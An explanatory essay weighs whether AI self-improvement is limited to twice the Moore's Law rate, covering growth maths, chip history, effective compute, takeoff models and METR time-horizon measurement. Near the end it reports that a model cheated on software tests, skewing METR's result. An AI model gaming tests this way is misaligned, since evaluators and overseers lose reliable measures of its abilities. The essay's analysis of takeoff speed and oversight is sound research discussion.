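# Is twice the Moore's Law rate an upper bound on how fast AI can improve itself?

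## Exponential growth, Moore's Law and AI takeoff

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability at research to a level far beyond it. It may never happen, and forecasters who expect it disagree about whether it would last decades, years or much less. They disagree mostly about a feedback loop in which AI systems can help design better AI systems, which can then help with the next round. Some forecasters think that even with this loop at full strength, growth would be limited to about twice the rate of Moore's Law, the decades-long exponential improvement of computer chips.

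### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each equal period of time. Exponential growth can be slow. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account earning 1 percent interest a year, which takes about 70 years to double. An economy growing at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. A constant percentage gives a constant doubling time, so either number is enough to specify the growth rate.

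A quantity that doubles every T months doubles 12/T times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) annually. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 100 gives the yearly percentage growth. For instance, a doubling time of 18 months gives a yearly factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, which is growth of about 59 percent. The formula for converting a yearly factor back to a doubling time is T = 12 × log 2 / log(yearly factor).

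| Doubling time | Yearly factor | Yearly growth | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41x | 41% | about 6x |
| 18 months | 1.59x | 59% | about 10x |
| 12 months | 2x | 100% | 32x |
| 9 months | 2.52x | 152% | about 100x |
| 5.2 months | 5x | 400% | 3,125x |

Fivefold growth is an increase of 400 percent, not 500, because the increase excludes the starting amount. Doubling a growth rate by halving the doubling time from 18 months to 9 squares the yearly growth factor (1.59 × 1.59 = 2.52), so annual growth rises from 59 percent to 152 percent. Doubling the percentage instead gives 118 percent, which corresponds to a doubling every 10.7 months. The usual shortcut for finding the doubling time in years, dividing 70 by the annual percentage, works well enough at typical bank interest rates but is inaccurate at these speeds. At 100 percent a year, it gives 8.4 months instead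 of the correct 12.

Forecasters often measure growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. One order of magnitude is about 3.3 doublings, which takes five years if each doubling takes 18 months and two and a half years if each takes 9 months.

### Moore's Law

Gordon Moore's original claim was narrower than what is now called Moore's Law. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components, such as transistors and resistors, a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the fixed cost of the chip and its package over more of them, but it also makes more of the chips faulty. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip, and that number had been doubling roughly every year. Moore, who then ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, saw no reason for this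 to change for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

By 1975 Moore had moved to Intel, and he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* page on the law says that Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, named it. Its meaning had already begun to change. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* points out that in 1975 Moore counted components on the most complex chips, whereas ten years earlier he had counted them on the cheapest. Moore attributed about a 20-fold gain since 1959 to larger chips and about a 32-fold gain to finer components. He attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", and he expected a slowdown because he thought engineers had nearly used it up.

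The 18-month figure seems to come from a colleague of Moore's at Intel, who combined the two-year doubling of components with the rise in clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. Moore later remarked, "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." By the 1990s people were applying the name "Moore's Law" to the processing power of a chip, to the power of whole computers, and to the computing power that a dollar buys. These are different claims, because a chip with twice the transistors need not run a program twice as fast, and its price depends on competition and demand as well as engineering.

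Moore's Law has been a good description of the long-run average but a poor guide to any particular five years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, an average of one doubling every 24 or 25 months. Within that period, the transistor count on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then about every 33 months, and only every 54 months in the Pentium years of the 1990s. Tuomi concludes that the law "never was valid", but that is harsher than these data require. The law is a historical regularity that took ever more money and research to sustain.

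For transistor counts, the regularity is now weakening. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, plotted the number of transistors on computers' central processors from 1975 to 2025 against a line that doubles every two years, and judged that the law is "definitely slowing". The counts come from a public database that grew out of a joint project with MIT, whose release Koomey (2026), in *MIT processor database just released*, describes. Chipmakers still have plans for further shrinking: the 2026 roadmap of imec, a Belgian research centre, extends to a "0.3nm" generation by 2038, as Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reported. (Such labels name a manufacturing generation and do not measure any part of the transistor.)

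However, smaller transistors may no longer be cheaper. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimated that making a billion transistors on a large AI chip costs about $5.40 on N5, a process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and about $11 on TSMC's much newer A16. These figures come from an analyst's proprietary model and were published to advertise a paid report. Bajarin puts more weight on the direction of the change than on the exact costs.

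Computing power per dollar, the loose modern sense of the law, has held up better. The research group Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, and found growth of about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years. That period is short, and the 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent. Growth was also uneven, at 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and then close to a doubling each year as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over the market. But the pace is nearly the same over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, or one doubling every 21 months. In Bajarin's model, costs climb most steeply for newer manufacturing processes than any of these chips use, so the effect of those costs may still be to come.

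The Moore's Law rate is best treated as a range, from a doubling every 24 months (41 percent a year) to a doubling every 18 months (59 percent a year). Twice the faster rate gives the more generous speed limit, a doubling every 9 months (152 percent a year), as shown in the table.

### From the intelligence explosion to effective compute

The idea that AI might improve itself is as old as Moore's article. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people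 how to keep it under control.

Good's argument leaves out how fast the machines would improve. Each could be better than the last even if the gains shrank or each round took longer. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study, therefore uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, for any process in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. Humans may still do nearly all the work, or none of it. The gains may explode, multiply the speed of progress by a constant, or shrink to nothing. In this broad sense the process has begun, since AI has already helped to find faster algorithms for multiplying matrices (a basic operation in AI software) and to write the code of new AI systems.

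Intelligence has no agreed unit, so many forecasters measure AI takeoff in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If a company doubles its stock of chips and finds algorithms that do the same job with a third of the computation, its effective compute grows sixfold. Because the two factors multiply, their doublings add up, so if computing power and software efficiency each double every 18 months, effective compute doubles every nine months.

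*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the simple formula that recent economic work relies on, L = C × A, where L is the amount of AI labour, C is the computing power devoted to AI research and A is the efficiency with which the AI uses it. Adding the human staff gives effective research capacity, the amount of AI research that people and AI systems together can do per unit of time, measured in researcher-equivalents. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers and AI systems that do the work of another 3,000 has a capacity of 4,000. Capacity measures the quantity of research work, not how much cleverer the AI has become.

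### Kinds of growth

A feedback loop can produce growth of very different shapes. The usual way to model it is an equation for the rate at which capability A increases:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here k is a constant, and the exponent p measures how strongly current capability affects the rate of progress. If p is 1, doubling capability exactly doubles the rate of progress, so growth is exponential. For example, capability might go from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16 in successive years, growing 100 percent each year.

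When p is below 1, growth is sub-exponential, so the percentage growth rate falls over time even if the absolute gains get bigger. For example, setting p to one half produces a series such as 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. The yearly gain rises from 3 to 9, while the yearly growth rate falls from 300% to 125%, 78% and then 56%.

Super-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. In the series 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, each number is the square of the one before, and the yearly growth rate rises from 100% to 300%, 1,500% and then 25,500%. The quantity is still finite at every future date. This growth arises when the right-hand side of the equation is k × A × log A, which is slightly more than proportional to A.

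If p is above 1, growth would reach infinity in finite time. Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3, and so on, each half as long as the last. The quantity then stands at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 after 0, 12, 18, 21 and 22.5 months. The doubling times add up to 24 months, so the quantity passes every finite number before the end of the second year. After the tenth doubling, only about 17 hours remain. Mathematicians call the end point a singularity, and reaching it would require the time for one round of improvement to shrink towards zero. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to get there. People who use a model with a singularity are assuming that the curve fits for a while and that something else takes over before the end.

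The distinction matters for any speed limit, because super-exponential growth that continues for long enough overtakes every exponential, including one that doubles every nine months. Felten wrote in the Princeton CITP post that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that human population growth had risen from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 percent, and that most measures of human output show the same acceleration over the long run. The historical evidence supports Christiano, since the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years. But that acceleration took many thousands of years, and Christiano accepted that growth rates cannot keep rising forever.

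### Why the speed matters

The speed of a takeoff determines how much time people have to notice what is happening, test the new systems and respond. Suppose a government agency needs six months to evaluate an AI system and decide what to do about it. If effective research capacity doubles every 18 months, it will grow by a factor of 1.26 in that time. If it doubles every nine months, it will grow by a factor of 1.59. If it doubles every month, it will grow by a factor of 64, and the system the agency evaluated will hardly matter by the time it reaches a decision.

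*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that larger jumps between one model and the next would deprive society of the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful AI. Faster AI research would probably also outpace safety work, companies' deliberation and public understanding. And it would widen the gap between competitors. A developer six months behind the leader is at a modest disadvantage when capacity doubles every 18 months and a hopeless one when it doubles every month, so faster growth makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

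A reliable limit of one doubling every nine months would rule out the most abrupt of these scenarios. A hundredfold increase in research capacity would still take five years, about as long as many governments need to pass and implement a major law.

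## The argument for the bound, premise by premise

Nobody seems to have published a complete argument for the doubled Moore's Law bound. The four-premise version below is reconstructed from the writings of people who doubt that takeoff would be very fast, and no single author defends every step.

1. Effective research capacity is computing hardware multiplied by software efficiency.
2. Neither hardware nor software efficiency can grow much faster than the Moore's Law rate, a doubling every 18 months.
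3. Handing the research over to AI does not raise either rate.
4. AI improves no faster than effective research capacity grows.

Therefore, AI cannot improve much faster than twice the Moore's Law rate, which is a doubling every nine months.

### What each premise claims

The conclusion follows from the premises. If hardware and software efficiency each take at least 18 months to double, their product takes at least nine months. Under premise 3, those limits still hold after AI takes over the work, and under premise 4, a limit on the amount of research also limits its results.

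Premise 1 ignores the human staff, but this doesn't undermine the upper bound, because a sum cannot grow by a larger percentage than its fastest-growing part. In the laboratory with 1,000 researchers and AI systems that do the work of another 3,000, doubling the AI's contribution raises total capacity from the equivalent of 4,000 researchers to 7,000, a factor of only 1.75.

Leaving out money is a more serious omission. The Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson built for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, splits the effective compute in the largest training run (the biggest single computation used to create an AI model) into three factors: the quality of the software, the computing power that a dollar buys, and the number of dollars spent. Their growth rates add up. Suppose that software and computing power per dollar each double every 18 months, as premise 2 allows, and that the developer's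 spending does too. Effective compute then doubles every six months, which is fourfold growth a year. A defender of the bound can reply that it describes what a fixed budget buys, since no company can keep doubling its spending forever. That reply saves the premise but weakens the bound, because a takeoff might last only a few years and spending can rise very quickly for that long.

Premise 2 combines a claim about hardware, which is backed by sixty years of data, with one about software, which Moore's forecasts did not cover. Premise 3 is the hardest to support because all the historical growth rates come from periods when humans did the research. Under this premise, those rates would stay the same however many AI researchers there were and however fast they worked.

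*Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, offers some support for premise 4. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden, explosive takeoff.) The essay argues that every significant gain in capability takes a doubling of resources. For example, a program that took two years to write can do significantly more than one that took a year, but nobody would notice the difference between 365 days of work and 366. The essay argues that science shows the same pattern, since its steady progress has needed exponentially more researchers and better tools. If this is right, capacity that doubles every nine months produces one significant gain every nine months, and premise 4 seems to hold. But a "significant gain" has no fixed size. With gains measured in software efficiency, premise 4 would fail if doubling the total research effort more than doubled the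 efficiency.

### What "twice" means

"Twice the Moore's Law rate" is ambiguous, and the readings diverge a lot over ten years.

| Reading | Yearly factor | Yearly growth | Doubling time | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors, each doubling every 24 months | 2x | 100% | 12 months | 32x | about 1,000x |
| One factor, with its yearly percentage doubled from 60 to 120 | 2.2x | 120% | 10.5 months | about 50x | about 2,700x |
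| Two factors, each doubling every 18 months | 2.52x | 152% | 9 months | about 100x | about 10,000x |
| Two factors, each doubling every 12 months | 4x | 300% | 6 months | about 1,000x | about 1,000,000x |

Premises 1 and 2 give a reason to multiply two factors, so the argument supports a figure of 152 percent a year if the base rate is a doubling every 18 months. Doubling the percentage is the most literal reading of "twice the Moore's Law rate," but the argument gives no reason to do it.

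The choice of base rate is harder to defend. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that Moore's original forecast of a doubling every year held from 1965 to 1975. The slower rates came later. An upper bound should arguably rest on the fastest rate the industry has sustained, not a typical one. The cap would then be fourfold growth a year, which over ten years allows a hundred times as much improvement as doubling every nine months.

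Even under the nine-month version of the bound, the laboratory with a capacity of 4,000 researcher-equivalents could grow to about 400,000 after five years and about 40 million after ten. In the comments under Felten's first Princeton CITP post, Christiano asked whether the growth of human output might one day reach 10 percent a year, or 100 percent, and suggested that most people would count a very large increase in growth rates as a singularity. Research capacity is not economic output, but someone who accepts the bound could still consistently expect AI to transform the world within a decade.

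### Felten's exponential hypothesis

Felten used Moore's Law as a yardstick for machine intelligence in a second post for Princeton CITP, from January 2018. After arguing that growth faster than any exponential was implausible, Felten took exponential growth to be "the obvious hypothesis". A bank account at 1 percent interest grows exponentially but slowly, so whether exponential growth is explosive depends on the rate. Felten thought the best available historical analogy for that rate was Moore's Law, at 60 percent a year.

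Moore's Law had improved computing power roughly ten-billion-fold in several decades. Felten called this a big deal, but said it had changed society gradually and had not altered the nature of human existence. He argued that this is because people don't value computing power for its own sake. They have to turn it into something they do value, such as better health, and the returns to doing so diminish sharply, so health improves at a rate closer to the growth of a bank account than to the improvement in chips.

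Felten did not present 60 percent a year, or twice that, as a maximum. He found it plausible that machine intelligence would grow far more slowly, because exponential gains in computing had produced only linear gains in chess ratings. He put the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion.

The post therefore gives premise 2 only weak support. Ruling out faster-than-exponential growth still allows any exponential rate, including a doubling every week, and one historical example cannot show which of those rates are impossible.

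*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) addresses the same gap differently. It shows that runaway growth requires improvement to rise more than proportionally with capability and resources. It bases limits on the speed of growth on engineering facts such as a facility's power supply, cooling and memory bandwidth. These limits support a cap better than an analogy with chips does, but the cap would rise whenever companies built larger facilities.

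### "Why AI may not foom"

The closest thing to a derivation of premise 3 is *Why AI may not foom*, a LessWrong essay from 2012. It treats an AI's intelligence as the quality of its software, u, multiplied by its hardware, h. The AI finds improvements to its own software at a rate proportional to its intelligence:

du/dt = r × h × u

Here r measures how easy the improvements are to find. If r and h stay fixed, the software improves exponentially at the rate r × h.

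To estimate this rate, the essay considers the moment when the AI is exactly as good at AI research as all the world's AI researchers combined. It then makes progress as fast as they do, and their progress has not been explosive. The essay places this moment in 2080, the median estimate among LessWrong users in 2011, and treats AI research as if it began in 2000. The software then contains 80 years of research, and the AI adds one more year's worth each year. The growth rate is 1/80, or about 1.3 percent a year, so the software takes about 55 years to double (the essay gives 58). If this were right, the AI would improve far more slowly than the bound of twice the Moore's Law rate allows.

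But the figure depends mostly on the assumptions. As a commenter on the essay objected, the starting year is arbitrary. The doubling time in this calculation is always about 0.69 times the number of years counted. Counting from 1956, the year of the field's founding workshop, gives 86 years. Starting in 2000 but changing the AI's arrival to 2030 gives 21 years.

The unit of measurement matters even more. The essay measures software by the years of work that went into it, which makes all past progress linear by definition. If software efficiency had instead been doubling every 18 months under human researchers, an AI that exactly matched them would keep it doubling at that rate, at least at first. The same reasoning then gives the Moore's Law rate, about 37 times as fast as the essay's own figure. Premise 3 depends on this version.

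The essay also holds hardware constant, assuming that developers would keep the AI from acquiring more machines. But in its equation, software progress is proportional to hardware. If the developers upgraded the AI's hardware at the Moore's Law rate, the software's growth rate would itself double every 18 months. With an initial growth rate of 1/80 a year, the first doubling of software quality would take about seven years instead of 55. The second would take a year and a half, and the third about ten months. This growth is super-exponential, and after about eight years the software would be improving faster than Moore's Law. So the model supports premise 3 only if hardware stays constant, which is inconsistent with premise 2.

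The equation also assumes that each doubling of software quality takes exactly twice as much work as the one before. Progress would accelerate if the work grew by less than that, and slow down if it grew by more. The essay acknowledges this and favours the exponential case largely because it is the obvious starting point.

Its argument about bottlenecks is better. If a programmer spends 5 percent of the working day searching through code, a perfect search tool would make the programmer only about 5 percent faster, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. This is known as Amdahl's law. AI research also consists of many tasks, so if AI speeds up only some of them, the others will limit how much faster the research can go. This is a good reason to expect modest effects from partial automation. The argument is weaker once AI can do every task, although experiments would still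 take time to run.

### Whether Moore's Law ran at a speed limit

A different defence of premise 3 starts from the steadiness of Moore's Law. The chip industry's research budgets rose greatly over the decades, yet its progress did not speed up to match. One possible explanation is that something other than effort or talent limited the industry's pace. Engineers have to simulate each new chip on the computers they already own, and manufacturers have to build the factories and learn from the first batches before the next generation can start. If steps like these set the pace, cleverer designers would not have helped much, and AI designers would face the same limit.

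Even so, the limit could allow a large speed-up. If a year of progress includes one month of simulation that no designer can shorten, an AI that did everything else instantly would make chips improve twelve times as fast. Premise 3 holds only if the unavoidable steps fill nearly the whole year.

The pace may also have been steady because companies aimed for it. Mollick (2006) describes the widespread view that Moore's Law was a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which companies used the law to set their production goals and then confirmed it by meeting them. If so, a company that was on schedule would have had little reason to pay to go faster, and the historical rate is little evidence of how fast the industry could have gone. Mollick also doubts that the law was as accurate as its reputation suggests. An uneven pace would be hard to reconcile with an industry that was always moving as fast as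 a constant limit allowed.

Chip designers already use computers to design better computers, so Moore's Law may already include the feedback loop and show how weak it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tested this idea with a thought experiment in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). He asked how much progress would slow down if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that the engineers could not learn how they worked. He did not claim to know, but he doubted that progress would change in proportion to the computing power. If he was right, simulation was probably not the main bottleneck, since faster computers would have relieved it. The remaining candidates are the factories and the human designers. AI could replace the designers, and we can't tell from growth data from the era of human research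 what would happen then.

### The case from history

The best evidence for the bound is that few technologies have kept improving faster than Moore's Law for decades. *Why AI may not foom* calls the law an outlier and repeats the well-known comparison that if cars had improved as much as chips over 30 years, a Rolls-Royce would cost $40 and go around the world eight times on a gallon of petrol.

Brooks explains that engineers could keep shrinking the parts of a chip without changing what it computed, because a digital circuit only has to distinguish yes from no. If the question is whether there is a pile of sand on the table, half as much sand still gives a clear answer, and so does half of that. Cars can't be shrunk in the same way because their passengers stay the same size.

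Software seems to have improved more slowly than hardware, at least in the older examples. *Why AI may not foom* cites a study of compilers, the programs that translate human-written code into machine instructions. Compiler research from about 1970 to 2001 made typical programs run 3.3 to 8.1 times faster, or 4 to 7 percent faster a year. The essay adds that databases became faster largely because chips did. A commenter objected that these figures leave out the invention of better algorithms, which had made some scientific simulations about a thousand times faster. Over the same 31 years, a thousandfold gain is 25 percent a year, still less than half the Moore's Law rate.

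This record makes it unlikely that AI could stay above the bound for decades. It is much weaker evidence about a few years, which may be all that a takeoff needs. Growth is often very fast for a short time. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of smartphones, whose sales and capabilities grew explosively from 2010 until about 2015, when the market became saturated. AI may be in such a period now. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a Forethought paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden, the effective compute behind AI development has grown roughly tenfold a year. That figure includes rising spending, which the bound leaves out, but it is about four times the yearly factor the bound permits.

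### Which premises the objections attack

Several objections imply that the cap is too low. Measurements of recent growth challenge premise 2, and so does the possibility of a new paradigm, an approach to AI so different that software efficiency jumps in a way the old trend didn't predict. Arguments about feedback challenge premise 3. In Forethought's model, software progress becomes between 2 and 32 times faster when AI takes over the research, with a median estimate of 8, and it keeps accelerating if the returns to research are high enough. High returns would also make premise 4 false. How far premise 3 fails also depends on how long each round of improvement takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats as a key parameter. If every round has to include months of training and testing, the old rates might continue even after AI takes over the research.

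Another weakness of premise 4 is that its comparison between the growth of research capacity and the improvement of AI means little until someone specifies how to measure improvement. For example, a system could double its software efficiency and gain only a few points on a test.

Other objections imply that growth could not continue even at the capped rate. New ideas may become harder to find, or growth may follow an S-curve and level off as AI runs short of computing hardware or training data. These objections don't refute any of the four premises, because an upper bound still holds when actual growth is slower. They do count against using the bound as a forecast, which would mean expecting research capacity to grow a hundredfold in five years and ten-thousandfold in ten.

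## What the percentage measures

A limit of 152 percent a year makes sense only for a quantity with a true zero. When a day warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the temperature rises 100 percent in Celsius but only 36 percent in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68. Neither percentage is meaningful, because both scales have an arbitrary zero. The Kelvin scale starts at the lowest possible temperature, so the rise of about 3.5 percent on that scale is meaningful.

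Intelligence has no agreed zero point, and people who quote growth rates for it are usually quoting the growth of something else. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad discusses, for example, the claim that machine intelligence has grown 33-million-fold in fifty years. That is 25 doublings, or one every two years, so the claim appears to restate Moore's Law. Thorstad asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for the claim to be true and still support the conclusions people draw from it. If it means the number of transistors, the claim may well be true, but we learn nothing from it about how much better machines have become at designing machines.

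A percentage limit on growth needs a quantity with a true zero, but that isn't enough. Side length and volume both have a true zero and both measure a cube's size, yet limiting the growth of the sides to 10 percent a year limits the growth of the volume to 33 percent. Anyone who proposes a limit therefore has to say which quantity it applies to, and why. Often the best reason for choosing a quantity is that amounts of it add up. Two identical warehouses have twice the volume of one and hold twice as many boxes, so a person who rents out storage should measure volume.

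### Computing power, researchers and cost

Computing power adds up, since two identical data centres perform twice as many operations per second as one. Software efficiency is a ratio that depends on the task. An algorithm can save two thirds of the work on one task and nothing on another, so effective compute has a definite growth rate only for a chosen task.

Even hardware has this problem. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, used Epoch AI's chip sales data to compare two measures of the world's capacity to run AI systems. Raw computing power, counted in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold in a year. Capacity to run AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold. The first figure is a doubling every 8.7 months, almost exactly the doubled Moore's Law bound, and the second is a doubling every five and a half months. (Both include money spent on extra chips,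 which the bound leaves out.)

Researcher-equivalents can be added together by definition, but someone has to decide how much AI work equals one researcher's. A count of AI systems can't replace that judgment. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist, assuming that they run on cheap models, but few of those would match a researcher. The conversion also varies by task. An AI that writes code as fast as a hundred engineers but cannot choose a research question is equivalent to a hundred people at coding and to none at choosing questions.

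The cost of a fixed result is easier to measure because money is a common unit. A price can't fall by more than 100 percent, so a bound of 152 percent a year has to apply to results per dollar. Growth at that rate means the price falls by about 60 percent a year, for example from $100 to $40. Stewart also reported that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. However, this measure covers only results that AI can already produce. Until a system can do a job, there is no price to compare with, so no percentage describes the change when a system first succeeds.

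### The chess record

Felten's case against an intelligence explosion relied on a measure of ability rather than resources. The second Princeton CITP post plots the strength of chess programs from the 1980s to 2018 in Elo points, the rating system chess players use. Computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially over that period, but the ratings rose in a "remarkably linear" way.

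Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. Exponential gains in a machine's intelligence, I, would produce only linear gains in its performance as a designer, so the rate of improvement would be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

dI/dt = k × log I

After a long time T, the solution grows roughly like T log T. The slope of T log T is log T + 1, and the logarithm of T log T is also close to log T when T is large, so the two sides of the equation match apart from the constant. This growth is barely faster than a straight line through the origin, which doubles between T = 100 and T = 200 while T log T grows 2.3-fold. The percentage growth rate keeps falling towards zero, so a limit of 152 percent a year would soon be irrelevant.

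In August 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord answered this kind of argument, though without naming Felten. As Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity. In the Bradley-Terry model, which underlies the system, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. In Elo points, the conversion is:

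odds of winning = 10^(rating gap / 400)

For a gap of 100 points, the odds are 10^0.25, or about 1.78 wins for every loss, counting a draw as half a win. That is a winning chance of 1.78/2.78, or 64 percent, the figure Felten gives. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78, so a gap of 400 points makes them ten to one. So if a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. For example, a program that gains 40 points a year improves its odds by 26 percent a year and doubles them every three years.

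Ord thinks it is unclear whether chess progress is better described as linear or exponential. That undermines Felten's description of the gains as "merely linear", but part of the argument still holds. Suppose that the effective compute behind chess programs doubled every nine months while their odds of winning doubled every three years. Doubling the odds would then take four doublings of compute, so the odds would grow as the fourth root of compute. If machine design worked like that, the rate of improvement would be proportional to I^(1/4), and intelligence would grow like T^(4/3). This is a little steeper than T log T but still far slower than any exponential. Exponential growth would require the odds to double with each doubling of compute, a gain of about 120 Elo points each time.

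The chess analogy is the weaker part of the argument. The feedback depends on how many months a better machine would save in designing its successor, which neither ratings nor odds measure. Felten admitted that nobody can know for sure whether machine design resembles chess, but he found diminishing returns of this kind "very plausible".

### What survives a change of scale

This problem also arises outside chess. If a measure A of an AI's ability grows exponentially, then log A, which measures the same ability, grows linearly. Two people can therefore report exponential progress or steady progress from the same data, depending on whether they plot A or log A. Ord notes that progress can even show increasing returns on one scale and diminishing returns on another.

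Whether growth would reach infinity in finite time is a test that still works after many changes of scale. If a quantity passes every finite number before a certain date, so does its logarithm, because the logarithm also grows without limit. Ord calls two measures "similar" when neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. If growth would reach infinity in finite time on one measure, it would do so at the same moment on every similar measure.

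This does little to support the doubled Moore's Law bound, which is a claim about percentage growth. Squaring a quantity halves its doubling time. A measure of AI progress that doubles every nine months grows exactly at the bound. Its square ranks AI systems in the same order but doubles every four and a half months, which exceeds the bound.

Two measures of the same progress can differ even in whether they reach infinity. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard measure of reliability in engineering. Suppose that an AI system fails on 10 percent of its tasks and that the failure rate drops by one percentage point a month. At the start, the system averages 10 tasks per failure. It averages 20 after five months and 100 after nine. A month later it never fails, so the average is infinite. No limit on percentage growth could hold in that last month. Yet the share of tasks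 completed correctly rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 percent. Ord compares this to a black hole's event horizon, where the first mathematical description had a singularity that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress, the 50 percent time horizon, has some of the same features. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. The system's time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an AI can work on its own. AI systems usually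 finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on the starting year. All are well above the bound.

| Trend | Doubling time | Yearly factor | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | about 260% |
| Time horizon since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | about 590% |
| Time horizon since 2024 | 89 days | about 17x | about 1,600% |
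| Doubled Moore's Law bound | 9 months | 2.52x | 152% |

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents the update, found that exponential growth had continued on tasks with checkable answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

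These figures don't refute the bound, because the time horizon doesn't measure research capacity. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, since a thousand workers could share them. A laboratory that buys twice as many chips and runs twice as many copies of its AI doubles its capacity without changing the AI's time horizon.

Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal gains in ability, even though hours have a true zero. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although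 both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI system's ability directly, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's time horizons. So the trend that is exponential in hours is nearly linear in estimated ability, much as exponential growth in the odds of winning at chess is linear in Elo. Their ability scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, so progress on it has no meaningful percentage growth rate.

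The doubling time is fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people really take, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changing every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that grew with the length of the task would change the growth rate, for example if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.

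A single measurement can be much less reliable. *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (The Decoder) reports that METR's (2026) result for the model ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how the evaluators treated the runs in which it cheated. That range spans over four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the pace since 2023. METR had already warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using.

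Ord sees the time horizon as somewhat like a mean time between failures. An AI with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of tasks in the test perfectly, however long they were, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other common summary of AI progress is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one number. A system's score on a single benchmark can't rise above 100 percent, so its growth has to slow near that limit, regardless of how the system's ability is changing. Combining easier and harder benchmarks avoids this ceiling. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index isn't tied to anything outside the tests, such as human working time, and is harder to interpret.

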